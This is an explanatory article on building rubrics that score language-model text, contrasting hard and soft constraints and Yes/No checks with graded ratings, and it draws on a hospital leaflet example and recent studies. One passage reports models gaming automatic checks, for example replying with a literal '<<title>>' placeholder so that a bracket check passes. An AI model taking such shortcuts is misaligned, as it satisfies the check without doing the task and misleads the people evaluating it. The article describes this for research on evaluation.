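# Scoring LLM-generated text against hard and soft constraints with Yes/No checks and graded ratings

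## Hard constraints, soft constraints and rubrics that contain both

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging a text, with rules for scoring each one. Teachers have marked essays with rubrics for decades, and developers of language models now use them to judge what their models write. Much of that writing has to meet both hard constraints, such as including a compulsory warning, and soft constraints, such as clear organisation, which a text can satisfy to different degrees. To cover both, an evaluator needs a rubric that combines Yes/No questions with graded scales, and has to decide how a failed check and a high rating affect the overall result.

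### A leaflet and its seven criteria

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to write a patient leaflet on a new blood-pressure tablet. The hospital's pharmacists draw up seven requirements.

| Label | Requirement | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The leaflet has 250 to 300 words | Yes or No |
| H2 | It has exactly four headed sections | Yes or No |
| H3 | It contains an instruction on when to seek urgent help | Yes or No |
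| H4 | It contains no brand names | Yes or No |
| S1 | Organisation | 1 to 5 |
| S2 | Clarity | 1 to 5 |
| S3 | Calm tone | 1 to 5 |

H1 to H4 are hard constraints. The leaflet either meets each one or breaks it, and no other merit makes up for a breach. A leaflet with no instruction on urgent help fails, even if its prose is soothing. S1 to S3 are soft constraints. The leaflet can meet them to different degrees, and the pharmacists may trade one against another. For example, they might accept a slightly awkward order of topics in return for much plainer wording.

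A constraint is a demand on the text, and a criterion is the scored item that the rubric's author writes to test it. A criterion is a Yes/No check if its only verdicts are met and not met, or a graded rating if it uses an ordered scale. Raters interpret a bare number from 1 to 5 differently, so the author usually adds anchors, which are descriptions or examples of what a point on the scale means. For S1, the anchor at 5 might be "each section answers one question a patient would have, in a sensible order", and the anchor at 1 might be "a patient looking for the dose would have to read the whole leaflet".

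A program can check some hard constraints, while others need a reader's judgement. A few lines of code can count the words for H1, but H3 needs a reader to decide whether "contact us if you feel unwell" amounts to an instruction on when to seek urgent help. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, also separate whether a criterion is hard from how it is checked. Their system, ReVeR, writes a rubric for each prompt and sorts the criteria into "hard rules", whose violation makes a response unacceptable, and "principles", which a response satisfies to a degree. Checking either kind may require a program or a reader's judgement.

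The word "structure" can refer to a hard constraint or a soft one. If the hospital asks for "a well-structured leaflet in four sections", it is setting two requirements. H2 covers the number of sections, which anyone can count, and S1 covers whether the sections help a patient find things, which takes judgement. A leaflet with the headings "General information", "More information", "Other information" and "Further details" passes H2 but deserves a low mark on S1. One with five sensible sections might earn a 5 on S1 despite failing H2. If the rubric had a single criterion named "structure", one rater could mark the number of sections and another their arrangement, and their scores would differ even though both had read the leaflet correctly.

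### The same idea in constrained optimisation

Constrained optimisation, the branch of mathematics concerned with finding the best option that satisfies given conditions, gives the distinction an exact form. Let X be the set of all texts the model could write. Let h₁(x) equal 1 if text x meets H1 and 0 if it does not, and likewise for h₂, h₃ and h₄. The hard constraints fix the set of admissible texts:

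F = { x in X : h₁(x) = h₂(x) = h₃(x) = h₄(x) = 1 }

Let u(x) be the merit of text x as measured by the soft ratings. The task is then to find the text in F with the largest u(x).

A 320-word leaflet rated five on every criterion lies outside F, so its ratings are ignored and a 280-word leaflet rated three on every criterion ranks above it. Inside F, only the ratings count, so a leaflet of 251 words has no advantage over one of 299.

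The formula leaves u open. If one draft scores 5 for organisation, 3 for clarity and 4 for tone, and another scores 3, 5 and 4, which is better depends on how much clarity matters relative to organisation. In 1992 Borning, Freeman-Benson and Wilson addressed this problem with a constraint hierarchy, which gives constraints different strengths. *Layer-of-Thoughts Prompting (LoT)* (2024) restates the idea with required constraints at level 0 and progressively weaker preferences at levels 1, 2 and so on. A solution must satisfy every constraint at level 0, and no other candidate that does so may do better on the preferences. The designer chooses a rule, called a comparator, that defines "better". If the pharmacists put clarity at level 1 and the other two qualities at level 2, and choose a comparator that takes the levels in order, the second draft wins.

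Researchers who build text generators adopted these terms. *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (2022) distinguishes hard from soft constraints by the function that matches a text to its constraint. For a hard constraint, the function is a binary indicator that rules out texts that violate it, while for a soft constraint it measures how close the text is in meaning to the constraint. This definition of "soft" is too narrow to cover the leaflet's calm tone, which is not a matter of similarity to anything in the request.

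Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction*, put both kinds into one expression. Their program sampled sentences with a probability proportional to

P(x) · β^v(x) · s(x)

Here P(x) is a language model's score for the sentence, v(x) is the number of hard constraints the sentence breaks, β is a small number between 0 and 1, and s(x) is a soft score from 0 to 1, such as the output of a program that detects positive sentiment. For question generation, the hard constraints required a word like "which" or "where" in first place and an auxiliary verb such as "is" in second or third. With β at 0.01, one breach makes a sentence a hundred times less likely and two make it ten thousand times less likely. But a sentence with a breach could still outscore one without if its P(x) and s(x) were high enough, which the strict definition of a hard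 constraint forbids.

Liu and Wang rule out that kind of compensation. Their score gives one point for each hard rule met and scales the principles so that together they add less than one point. Principles therefore affect the ranking only among texts that meet the same number of hard rules. A leaflet that breaks one hard rule still outranks one that breaks two, whereas in the textbook picture the set F would exclude both. Liu and Wang want to train models on these scores, and a training signal that treated every failed draft the same would presumably give them little to learn from. *OpenRubrics* (2025), which generates rubrics automatically, uses the same labels, prompting a model to tag every item as either "Hard Rule" or "Principle".

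### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

The word "rubric" comes from the Latin for red. Monks who copied sacred books began each major section with a large red letter, and the word came to mean a heading. Around the 1970s, specialists who scored students' compositions began using it for their scoring rules. *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (James Popham, ASCD, 1997) describes this history and lists three parts of a rubric: the criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a scoring strategy.

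The scoring strategy may be holistic or analytic. A holistic scorer considers all the criteria together and gives the leaflet one overall grade. An analytic scorer scores each criterion separately and may then add up the scores. This distinction is older than the present use of "rubric". In *The Method of Reading the Foreign Service Examination in English Composition*, Coward (1950) compared the examination's existing "atomistic" grading with a "holistic" reading of each composition as a whole. The comparison was made because critics thought the existing method was unreliable and missed the most important parts of writing ability.

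*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts three levels of rubric detail from educational assessment to language models. Holistic and analytic rubrics keep their meanings from education. An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a minimal proposition, so the evaluator judges only whether it is met, not how much. Chen and colleagues regard holistic rubrics more as a forerunner of rubric-based evaluation than as a full member of it. Some education researchers reserve "rubric" for tools that describe each level of performance, and they would call a list of Yes/No items a checklist.

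In these terms, the leaflet's rubric has four atomic criteria and three analytic ones. The pharmacists could make it wholly atomic by replacing the clarity rating with questions such as "Does the leaflet explain 'hypertension' in everyday words?" and "Does every sentence have fewer than 25 words?" These questions would be easier to answer, but a leaflet could get a Yes on every one and still confuse patients.

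Many evaluations use only one format. *Prosa* (Malaquias Jr. et al., 2026) describes two lines of work: InfoBench, which splits an instruction into pass/fail requirements and reports the share that a response meets, and benchmarks such as FLASK, which use graded scales. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that accepts both formats in a single rubric, along with "nominal" criteria, whose answers are unordered categories. The paper also introduces CHARM-100, a test set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria: a Yes/No check on factual accuracy, four graded ratings and a nominal item on length. In some conversations the criteria deliberately conflict, for instance when a reply reads naturally but is factually wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found no earlier benchmark that combined all three types and supplied reference scores for each sample. Direct evidence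 on mixed rubrics is therefore recent, and much of what evaluators know about them comes from studies of a single format.

### The trouble with one overall score

A single grade is quick to give, but readers can disagree widely about it, as studies of essay marking showed long before language models. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven or more of the nine possible. The median correlation between two readers was .31, where 1 would mean that they ranked and spaced the papers identically. These figures describe grading at its least controlled, since the researchers wanted to expose differences of opinion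 and did not try to produce agreement.

Developers of language models returned to the single grade when they needed to assess more text than people could read. They used LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score a text, with or without a rubric. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and had each judge rate every response overall ten times. The most consistent judges gave their most frequent score only 70 to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40 to 50% of the time. Ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 5, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the response GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised the figure to 92.6%, which means the judge gave both responses the same score in 42.5% of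 pairs.

Part of the instability arose because Girrbach and colleagues ran the judges with a setting that adds randomness to their answers. The judges were also models of modest size by current standards. The experiment did not compare overall ratings with separate ones, so it shows that a single grade can be imprecise, but not that splitting it would make the scoring more precise.

One argument for splitting is that it makes disagreements between judges easier to trace. If one judge gives the leaflet an overall 4 and another gives it 2, the second may have noticed that the urgent-help instruction is missing, or may have disliked the tone. *SESSE* (2026) makes this argument about judges that pick the better of two responses. When two of them disagree on an overall verdict, nobody can locate the reason, whereas anyone can recheck a verdict on a single criterion. Malaquias Jr. et al. add that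 an overall score requires a judge strong enough to weigh many qualities at once. Both works use these points to motivate their own methods, and mostly argue for them rather than measure them. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, an overall score can hide a failed hard constraint, because a leaflet can get 4 out of 5 while lacking the one sentence a patient in trouble would need.

### Reliability and validity

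A score is reliable if another rater, or the same rater a week later, would give the same one, and valid if it captures what matters. Coward considered both in 1950, asking which of two grading methods was more reliable and whether they measured the same abilities. In *Analytic or Holistic*, Jönsson and Balan made the same distinction in an experiment with 24 teachers, treating agreement between the teachers as evidence of reliability and the teachers' stated reasons for their grades as evidence of validity.

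*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) adopts the rule from measurement theory that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Scores that change at random cannot measure anything, and consistent scores may still measure the wrong thing. Any two raters using the same word counter will agree on H1 every time, but their agreement doesn't show whether a patient can use the leaflet.

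Some disagreement between readers reflects different views of good writing. Diederich and colleagues analysed the correlations among their 53 readers and found five "schools of thought" behind the systematic differences in grading, although more than half of the variation was random or peculiar to single readers. Training everyone to follow one school will raise reliability, but the scores will be valid only if that school is right about what matters. Popham saw a similar tension in classrooms. Detailed scoring rules tend to raise agreement between scorers. Criteria tied to one specific task also make agreement easy, but he thought those criteria "essentially worthless" for teaching. He judged them by their usefulness to teachers, a standard that an evaluator of patient leaflets need not share.

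A rubric has content validity if its criteria cover what they should and leave out what they should not. This is the easiest part of a rubric's validity to address. The leaflet's rubric falls short because none of its seven criteria covers medical accuracy, so a leaflet with the wrong dose could pass all four checks and score five on all three ratings.

A panel of experts can test whether each existing criterion belongs. Aich and colleagues use the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. If n of N experts call a criterion essential, its ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2), which ranges from −1 to 1. If all five experts on a panel call the urgent-help instruction essential, it scores 1. If only two call the ban on brand names essential, it scores (2 − 2.5) / 2.5, or −0.2. The ratio would not reveal the missing accuracy criterion, because the panel votes only on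 items already in the rubric.

Aich and colleagues also compared such votes with the weights in rubrics that human experts had written for two benchmarks of AI agents. In 10 of 48 rubrics, requirements that the panel considered less essential carried more weight. But the panel consisted of five expert personas that a language model had generated for each task, so the result shows that human authors and simulated experts disagreed, without establishing which side was right.

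## Deciding which requirements are hard and which are soft

The hospital's pharmacists called H1 to H4 hard, but they could have had a different reason for each. Researchers call a requirement hard when a program can check it, when the text fails its purpose without it, or when its only possible scores are Yes and No. Many requirements have all three properties, but each can occur without the others. An author who confuses them may write a rubric that rejects good leaflets and passes dangerous ones.

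### Three meanings of "hard"

Researchers who train language models to follow instructions usually call a requirement hard if a program can check it. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that rewards a model when its response meets every constraint in a prompt. A language model first sorts the constraints into hard and soft. The sorting prompt defines hard constraints as "explicit verifiable requirements with clear yes/no validation", such as three bullet points or exactly 100 words. Soft constraints are open-ended demands that need human judgement, such as an emotional tone.

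The model first classifies a constraint by how it can be verified, as hard if a script could measure it and soft if it needs subjective interpretation. It then looks at the content, counting numerical and structural demands as hard and qualitative or stylistic ones as soft. Neither step depends on how much a breach would matter.

*VerIF* (2025) defines hard constraints even more narrowly, as only those on length, format and keywords. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also calls constraints hard only if fixed rules or code can verify them. But *SEIF* (2026) lists word counts, paragraph counts and standard data formats as "soft", so a 50-word limit is hard in VerIF and soft in SEIF. Sorting constraints by how they can be checked makes sense for training, because training needs scores for a great many responses and code can produce them with little compute. The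 sorting isn't meant to rank requirements by importance.

Other researchers call a requirement hard when it is mandatory. In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a planning assistant whose users type in their own rules and mark each one as hard if a plan must never violate it, or soft if it is a preference with some flexibility. Liu and Wang's "hard rules" and the leaflet's hard constraints are also mandatory.

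Whether a constraint is hard or soft doesn't determine the format of its score. Guo and colleagues, VerIF and *Replay Failures as Successes* all use a language model to give soft constraints a Yes/No verdict. Guo and colleagues then reward a response only if it passes every check, which makes their soft constraints as binding as their hard ones. A response with the wrong emotional tone earns nothing, just like one with the wrong number of bullet points.

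The leaflet's requirements combine these properties in different ways.

| Requirement | Can a program check it? | Is it essential? | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: 250 to 300 words | Yes | Only if the length affects how patients use the leaflet | Yes or No |
| H3: when to seek urgent help | Not reliably | Yes | Yes or No |
| H4: no brand names | Mostly, given a list of names | Depends on the reason for the ban | Yes or No |
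| S2: clarity | Only through stand-ins such as sentence length | Up to a minimum | 1 to 5 |

If the pharmacists treated the easily checked requirements as hard and the rest as soft, and rejected every leaflet that broke a hard one, they would reject a sound leaflet for being 305 words long. The urgent-help instruction would be soft, so a leaflet without it could recover the lost points through elegant prose.

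Sorting rules by whether code can check them would also leave most of them soft in some fields, including programming. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models followed the working rules of coding projects. It labelled each rule by its "modality", such as whether it states a requirement, and treated the method of checking separately. Requirements made up 60% of its 642 rules, but in the main experiment purely automatic checks covered only 13.3% of the verdicts, and a language model took part in nearly all the rest.

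A text can also pass an automatic check without serving the check's purpose. Guo and colleagues give the example of a request for a blog title in double angle brackets. A model can reply with the literal placeholder "<<title>>", which satisfies a program that looks for the brackets. The essential requirement is that there be a title, and checking that takes judgement. They therefore added a second Yes/No verdict, in which a language model judges whether the response does what the user wanted. With this addition, the model took such shortcuts on 7.6% of the trap instructions written to tempt it, down from 14.5%.

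### Sorting the requirements

To decide whether a requirement is hard or soft, an author can ask what harm breaking it would do and whether any other merit could make up for the breach. The author can also ask whether a competent rater could tell from the text if it is met, but the answer affects only how to score the requirement.

The urgent-help instruction (H3) is the clearest case of a hard requirement. A patient with a dangerous reaction who can't find it may wait at home, and good organisation elsewhere in the leaflet won't make up for that. A competent rater can usually tell from the text whether a leaflet meets H3, provided the pharmacists decide in advance whether the instruction must name the symptoms and tell the patient where to go.

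The word limit, H1, is less clear, because it depends on what happens if the leaflet exceeds 300 words. If the leaflet has to fit on a printed card, H1 is hard, because the last lines may be cut off. Even then, the real requirement is that the text fits the card, and the word count is a convenient stand-in for it. If the pharmacists only wanted something short, H1 is soft even though it is easy to check, because a clear leaflet of 310 words is better than a muddled one of 290.

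Whether the ban on brand names (H4) is hard also depends on its purpose. If the hospital supplies an unbranded version of the tablet, a patient who reads a brand name might take both products and double the dose, which would make H4 hard. If the ban is only house style, H4 is soft. It still gets a Yes/No score, but a breach should lower the leaflet's overall score slightly without disqualifying it.

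Some qualities, such as tone, are soft over most of their range but have a hard minimum. A slightly stiff leaflet does little damage, but one that frightens patients into stopping their tablets could do a lot. The pharmacists could use a Yes/No check for whether the leaflet discourages patients from taking the tablet as prescribed, and a graded rating for the rest of the tone requirement.

Medical accuracy, which was missing from the original seven criteria, is a hard requirement because a wrong dose can do serious harm and nothing compensates for it. A rater cannot tell from the leaflet alone whether the dose is right, but the difficulty of checking a requirement should not affect whether it is classed as hard or soft. The pharmacists have to give the rater the approved product information or assign the check to someone who knows the drug.

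The first sorting may need to change once people see real drafts. In Lee and colleagues' study with 12 everyday users, who planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party, five changed some preferences from soft to hard after seeing that the plan had not met them. They may have realized that those preferences mattered more than they had thought. They may also have used the stricter label to force the assistant to comply, which is a poor reason to reclassify a requirement in a rubric. Asking again about harm and compensation would help distinguish these cases.

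### Breaking a soft quality into checks

Guo and colleagues used a language model to break each soft constraint into a list of Yes/No questions. To test whether the lists helped, they trained a small model with a single question in place of each list. The single-question model scored 79.5% on IFEval, a widely used test of instruction following, compared with 83.7% for the model trained with the full lists. It also averaged lower across 12 general benchmarks, at 64.0 compared with 67.2.

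That result supports detailed checks as a training signal. It is weaker evidence that they capture soft qualities, because IFEval contains only instructions that code can verify, such as a minimum number of words. A model could score higher on IFEval without getting better at tone or style.

To score the leaflet's organisation, the pharmacists might ask whether the dose comes before the side effects, whether each heading names the topic of its section, and whether each topic appears in only one place. Two raters would probably agree on these answers more often than on a mark out of five. Counting the Yes answers still gives a graded score, from zero to three.

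But the total now measures how many of the chosen signs are present. A leaflet that opens with a warning about dizziness, because patients must know about it before their first dose, would fail the question about order even if a rater found it better organised. Each check also needs a cut-off, which discards information about how far above or below it a text falls. If the limit is 25 words, a sentence of 26 words fails just as one of 60 does. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who built the *RubricBench* benchmark entirely from Yes/No items, acknowledge that the format favours verifiability over nuance and may suit creative writing poorly.

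Lee and colleagues had each of 12 everyday users try the assistant with both kinds of constraint, with only one kind and with neither. The users found the version with only hard constraints significantly less useful and less satisfying than the version with both. However, the program that verified hard constraints took about three minutes per check, so some of the dissatisfaction may have come from waiting. The version with only soft constraints did not differ significantly from the version with both in usefulness or satisfaction, though users needed more rounds of correction.

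For a single quality, the pharmacists could write Yes/No checks for the failures that would do harm, such as an unexplained medical term in the dosing instructions, and keep a graded rating for everything else.

### Who draws the line

The people who will use a text know which failures they cannot accept, but they may struggle to put exact numbers on the rest. An earlier version of Lee and colleagues' assistant had a slider for the strictness of each rule. Users found it hard to choose a value or predict its effect, so the researchers replaced the slider with the two labels.

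Six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant, then used the new version on planning tasks from their own work. They quickly listed hard constraints such as budgets, deadlines and regulations, but found soft ones harder to express and often left them blank. Three of them still thought soft constraints helped with uncertainty or minor flexibility. These observations come from only six people using one tool, but they suggest that pharmacists asked for "requirements" will readily list rules like H1 to H4 and may need prompting to describe good organisation.

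Evaluators increasingly ask a language model to write the rubric, since experts are slow and expensive. RubricBench tests how much is lost by replacing them. It contains 1,147 comparisons, each with an instruction, two responses and a record of which response people preferred. Zhang and colleagues chose misleading cases, such as those where the worse response was much longer or better formatted. For each instruction, two annotators separately wrote Yes/No items without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

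The researchers then asked language models to pick the better of two responses, either without a rubric, with a rubric the model had written itself, or with the human rubric. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
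| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Across the seven models tested, human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points compared with the models' own rubrics. Extra computation did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% as it generated more rubrics, up to 32, but reached 75.4% with only two items from the human rubric.

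People also did badly with the model-written rubrics. On a random sample of 100 comparisons, human evaluators were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini itself scored 83% and 54%. Since both humans and Gemini did worse with Gemini's rubrics, this is good evidence that the rubrics were the main problem. The gap may be smaller on ordinary texts, because Zhang and colleagues selected comparisons that expose poor judgement, and newer models may write better rubrics.

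To find the flaws in the model-written items, the researchers compared them with the human-written ones. Five automatic methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human items, and 54% to 76% of the items they produced matched no human item. The matching was strict, so a sensible item counted as a miss if it was broader than its human counterpart.

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model rate each item from 1 to 5 for rigidity (how little room it leaves for variation) and necessity (how essential it is to the user's request). An exact word count, for example, would be very rigid but might be unnecessary. The two ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 for human-written items and 0.13 for model-written ones. Items that were rigid but unnecessary made up 8.4% of the human rubrics and 13.7% of the model-written ones, so humans were somewhat better at reserving strict wording for essential requirements.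 This is the most direct evidence on whether models confuse checkable requirements with essential ones, but it relies on one model's ratings.

Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, got a more favourable result with broader criteria. They asked five language models to design criteria for four kinds of text: chatbot answers, casual dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each model usually produced five to seven criteria per task, each with a definition and a scale. When the models saw only a description of the task, between 67% and 92% of their distinct criteria corresponded to ones people had written.

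This is compatible with RubricBench because the studies compared different things. Siro and colleagues looked at general qualities, such as coherence and fluency, that apply to a whole class of texts, while RubricBench looked at the requirements of a particular instruction. A model may correctly identify clarity as a criterion for leaflets but leave out the requirement that this leaflet include an instruction on urgent help.

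Siro and colleagues then had different models apply the criteria. Using criteria written by Llama, the models agreed well on dialogue, with agreement coefficients between 0.73 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect. For biomedical summaries, no coefficient was above 0.19. The researchers conclude that each model has its own "evaluation dialect", which other models can only partly interpret. But the biomedical task was also difficult with the human rubric. When the models applied it to those summaries, their scores correlated with human scores at 0.30 or less, so the model-written criteria are only one possible cause of the disagreement.

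Whoever decides which requirements are hard also has to tell the judge. In one RubricBench case, the human rubric required complete, directly usable code. The judge noted that one response lacked it, then chose that response anyway for its better explanation. Zhang and colleagues call this the "soft-constraint fallacy", because the judge treated a mandatory item as something other merits could offset. They suggest marking items as hard or soft to prevent this, but did not test whether it works.

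### Requirements that nobody states

Some of the most important requirements never appear in the request. Someone who asks for an explanation of blockchain for their grandparents expects it to avoid jargon, and a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes. RubricBench's annotators wrote rubric items for these unstated expectations as well as for explicit demands. In their survey, Chen and colleagues treat "implicit-expectation" rubrics as a separate type.

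Methods that extract only stated rules will miss these requirements. The prompt in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) restricts a model to explicit constraints that code can check, which suits a training method that needs reliable automatic verdicts. For the hospital's request, this prompt would keep the word limit but omit medical accuracy, which the pharmacists took for granted.

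In a finance example from RubricBench, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that invents a rate of 3% over one that asks the user.

The same problem probably explains much of the models' poor performance on safety. People who make harmful requests don't ask the model to refuse, so the rubric's author has to add that requirement. Accuracy on the safety comparisons was between 25% and 39% with model-written rubrics, well below chance, and between 89% and 95% with human-written ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a rubric that gave a response credit for including details it should have withheld.

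To find unstated requirements, the pharmacists could imagine a leaflet that meets every written criterion and ask what a patient or doctor might still complain about. The dose might be wrong, or the print too small for an older reader. They still have to put each candidate requirement through the questions about harm and compensation, because authors can also invent requirements that nobody has. When a RubricBench user asked for code to translate database queries, a model-written rubric required a specific software library that the user never mentioned.

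Experts may disagree about what a user expects. RubricBench's senior reviewers kept only items that had consensus and removed subjective or non-essential ones. This gives a benchmark a cleaner standard but leaves out the disputed cases. The hospital cannot drop a requirement just because its pharmacists disagree about it. If one thinks the leaflet must warn against alcohol and another thinks the warning is optional, they have to settle the question before scoring starts, or each rater will decide it separately.

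## Writing and verifying Yes/No checks

Once the pharmacists have agreed on what they require, they have to word each check so that different raters reach the same verdict.

### From a requirement to a verdict

A requirement may contain more than one demand. H3 requires the leaflet to name the symptoms that call for urgent help and to tell the patient whom to contact. "Call an ambulance if you have a serious reaction" tells the patient whom to contact but not how to recognise a serious reaction. If H3 has only one check, one rater might pass this sentence and another might fail it. Splitting H3 into two checks lets both raters record that the contact is present and the symptoms are missing. The leaflet must still pass both checks, because either piece of information is of little use without the other.

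The author then has to define the terms. Word processors usually treat anything between two spaces as a word, so "5 mg" is two words and "5mg" is one. A leaflet close to 300 words could therefore pass H1 under one counting rule and fail under another. For H2, a program that counts every line in heading style will count five headings in a leaflet with a title and four sections. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tests models on prompts with up to 20 instructions, reports a similar bug in which one of its programs treated the line of markup that opens a code block as a short title.

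The check must also state its tolerance. H1 already allows a range of 50 words, and adding 5% would only raise the upper limit to 315. H4 allows no tolerance, because a single brand name can cause a double dose. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, makes a similar distinction. Percentage tolerances suit comparisons between numbers, but they are wrong for a criterion where any failure proves an error.

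Raters also need to know what evidence determines the answer. In van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, language models applied a checklist to research papers. The prompt required them to explain their reasoning, quote the supporting passages word for word and then answer Yes or No. If the information was missing or unclear, they had to answer No.

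That rule works for H3 because an instruction that confuses a rater will probably confuse a patient too. It would not work for a check on whether the dose is correct. For that check, a rater without the approved product information should answer "cannot tell" and pass the leaflet to a pharmacist.

"Not applicable" is for checks that make sense only for some texts. H1 to H4 apply to every draft of this leaflet. But if the hospital reused the rubric for other medicines, it might add a check for a warning about driving, which only some of them need. For the rest, a No would penalise the leaflet for correctly leaving out the warning, and a Yes would credit it for a warning it doesn't contain. "Not applicable" removes the check from that leaflet's score.

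After these decisions, the four hard constraints have become five checks.

| Check | Wording | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The leaflet has at least 250 and at most 300 words, including headings | The hospital's word counter |
| H2 | It has exactly four headings, not counting the title, each with at least one full sentence below it | A count of lines in heading style, then a quick look by a reader |
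| H3a | It names all five warning signs on the pharmacists' list | A quotation for each sign; No if unclear |
| H3b | It says which service to contact if a warning sign appears | A quotation; No if unclear |
| H4 | It contains none of the brand names on the pharmacists' list | A search that ignores capitals, then a reader who looks for misspellings |

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Aich and colleagues catalogued nine rubric defects from experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models. Most of these defects can affect an individual check.

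| Defect | Example for the leaflet |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The advice is appropriate", with no explanation of "appropriate" |
| Ungrounded verification | "The dose is correct", with no reference dose |
| Bundled demands | "The leaflet is accurate, complete and calm", as one check |
| Missing criteria | No check on medical accuracy |
| Rigidity | The urgent-help instruction must use one exact sentence, though the hospital never asked for that |
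| Redundancy | One check for "at most 300 words" and another for "not over 300 words" |
| Hackability | "The leaflet mentions at least ten symptoms", relevant or not |
| Misalignment | "The leaflet explains how chemists discovered the drug" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Ten points for the word count and one for the urgent-help instruction |

Subjective and ungrounded items are easy to confuse. An item that asks whether something is "appropriate" is subjective unless the rubric defines the word. "The dose is correct" is clear but ungrounded, because the rater has nothing to compare the dose with. Aich and colleagues also count "exactly 20 pages" as ungrounded if the rubric doesn't specify a page format, and H1 would have the same fault without a rule for counting words.

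Aich and colleagues tested whether these defects produce measurable changes by damaging copies of 60 rubrics written by human experts. In the main test, each copy had one of eight defects in about half of its criteria; they tested faulty weighting separately. They calculated 17 measures for each rubric, such as the number of criteria and how essential a panel of simulated experts considered them. A simple statistical classifier identified the correct defect from the changes in these measures 75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

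Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the task and the rubric, was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and did not identify any of the 60 with ungrounded items. The classifier had an unfair advantage because it could compare each damaged rubric with the original, which the author of a new rubric cannot do. Still, the model's misses are a reason for caution about having a language model proofread a rubric. An item such as "the dose is correct" reads well, so a proofreader may not notice that the reference dose is missing.

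Automatic measures of rubric quality can also mislead. When Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria, the rubrics scored higher for relevance, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task. A program that wrote rubrics to maximise that score would therefore learn to merge criteria.

### Code, people and LLM judges

A program, a person or an LLM judge can answer a Yes/No check. Checking with code became common in this field after *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark. Its 541 prompts each contain one to three constraints, drawn from 25 types that code can check, such as length, keywords and format.

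IFEval has a loose score as well as a strict one because exact checks can reject good replies. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model bolds those words, the formatting characters can make a strict check fail. The loose score also tests altered copies of the reply, such as one without its first line, and passes the reply if any version passes. It accepts some good replies that the strict score rejects, but also some bad ones, since a reply that is too long may meet the word limit once its first line is removed.

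Audits of checking programs mostly find that they are too strict. For *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, a person rechecked 100 of the program's verdicts without seeing them and disagreed with eight. In all eight, the program had failed a text that met the requirement, so about one in six of its 47 failures was wrong. None of its 53 passes was wrong, although a sample this small cannot rule out an error rate of around 5%. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, 18 of 19 audited programs matched human labels exactly once the title bug was fixed, and the other was too strict. The software study found 28 defects in its own checks, of which 24 failed good work and two passed bad work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model.

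Small settings can greatly affect how many correct answers a checker accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of programs that mark answers in mathematics and other subjects, describes an audit that tested four configurations on the same set of correct answers, rewritten in equivalent forms. The configurations accepted between 54% and 95% of them. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused most of the failures.

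Wrongly passing a leaflet is worse than wrongly failing one, because it could harm a patient rather than just require another draft. The search for H4 is more likely to wrongly pass a leaflet, because it will miss a misspelt brand name. The pharmacists should therefore recheck a sample of the leaflets that pass as well as those that fail.

People can judge H3 and notice when a leaflet that passes every check is still useless, but they are slow. In the study by van der Kuil and colleagues, experts needed about 20 minutes per paper for 21 items. An LLM judge is faster and can also read for meaning, though it may be poor at counting.

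*VerIF* compared code with LLM judges. Each test item had an instruction and two responses, and each method had to choose the response that followed the instruction better. In some pairs the worse response broke only length, format or keyword constraints, while in others it broke only style or content constraints.

| Method | Length, format or keywords | Style or content | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
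| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| LLM judge only (Qwen2.5-72B) | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
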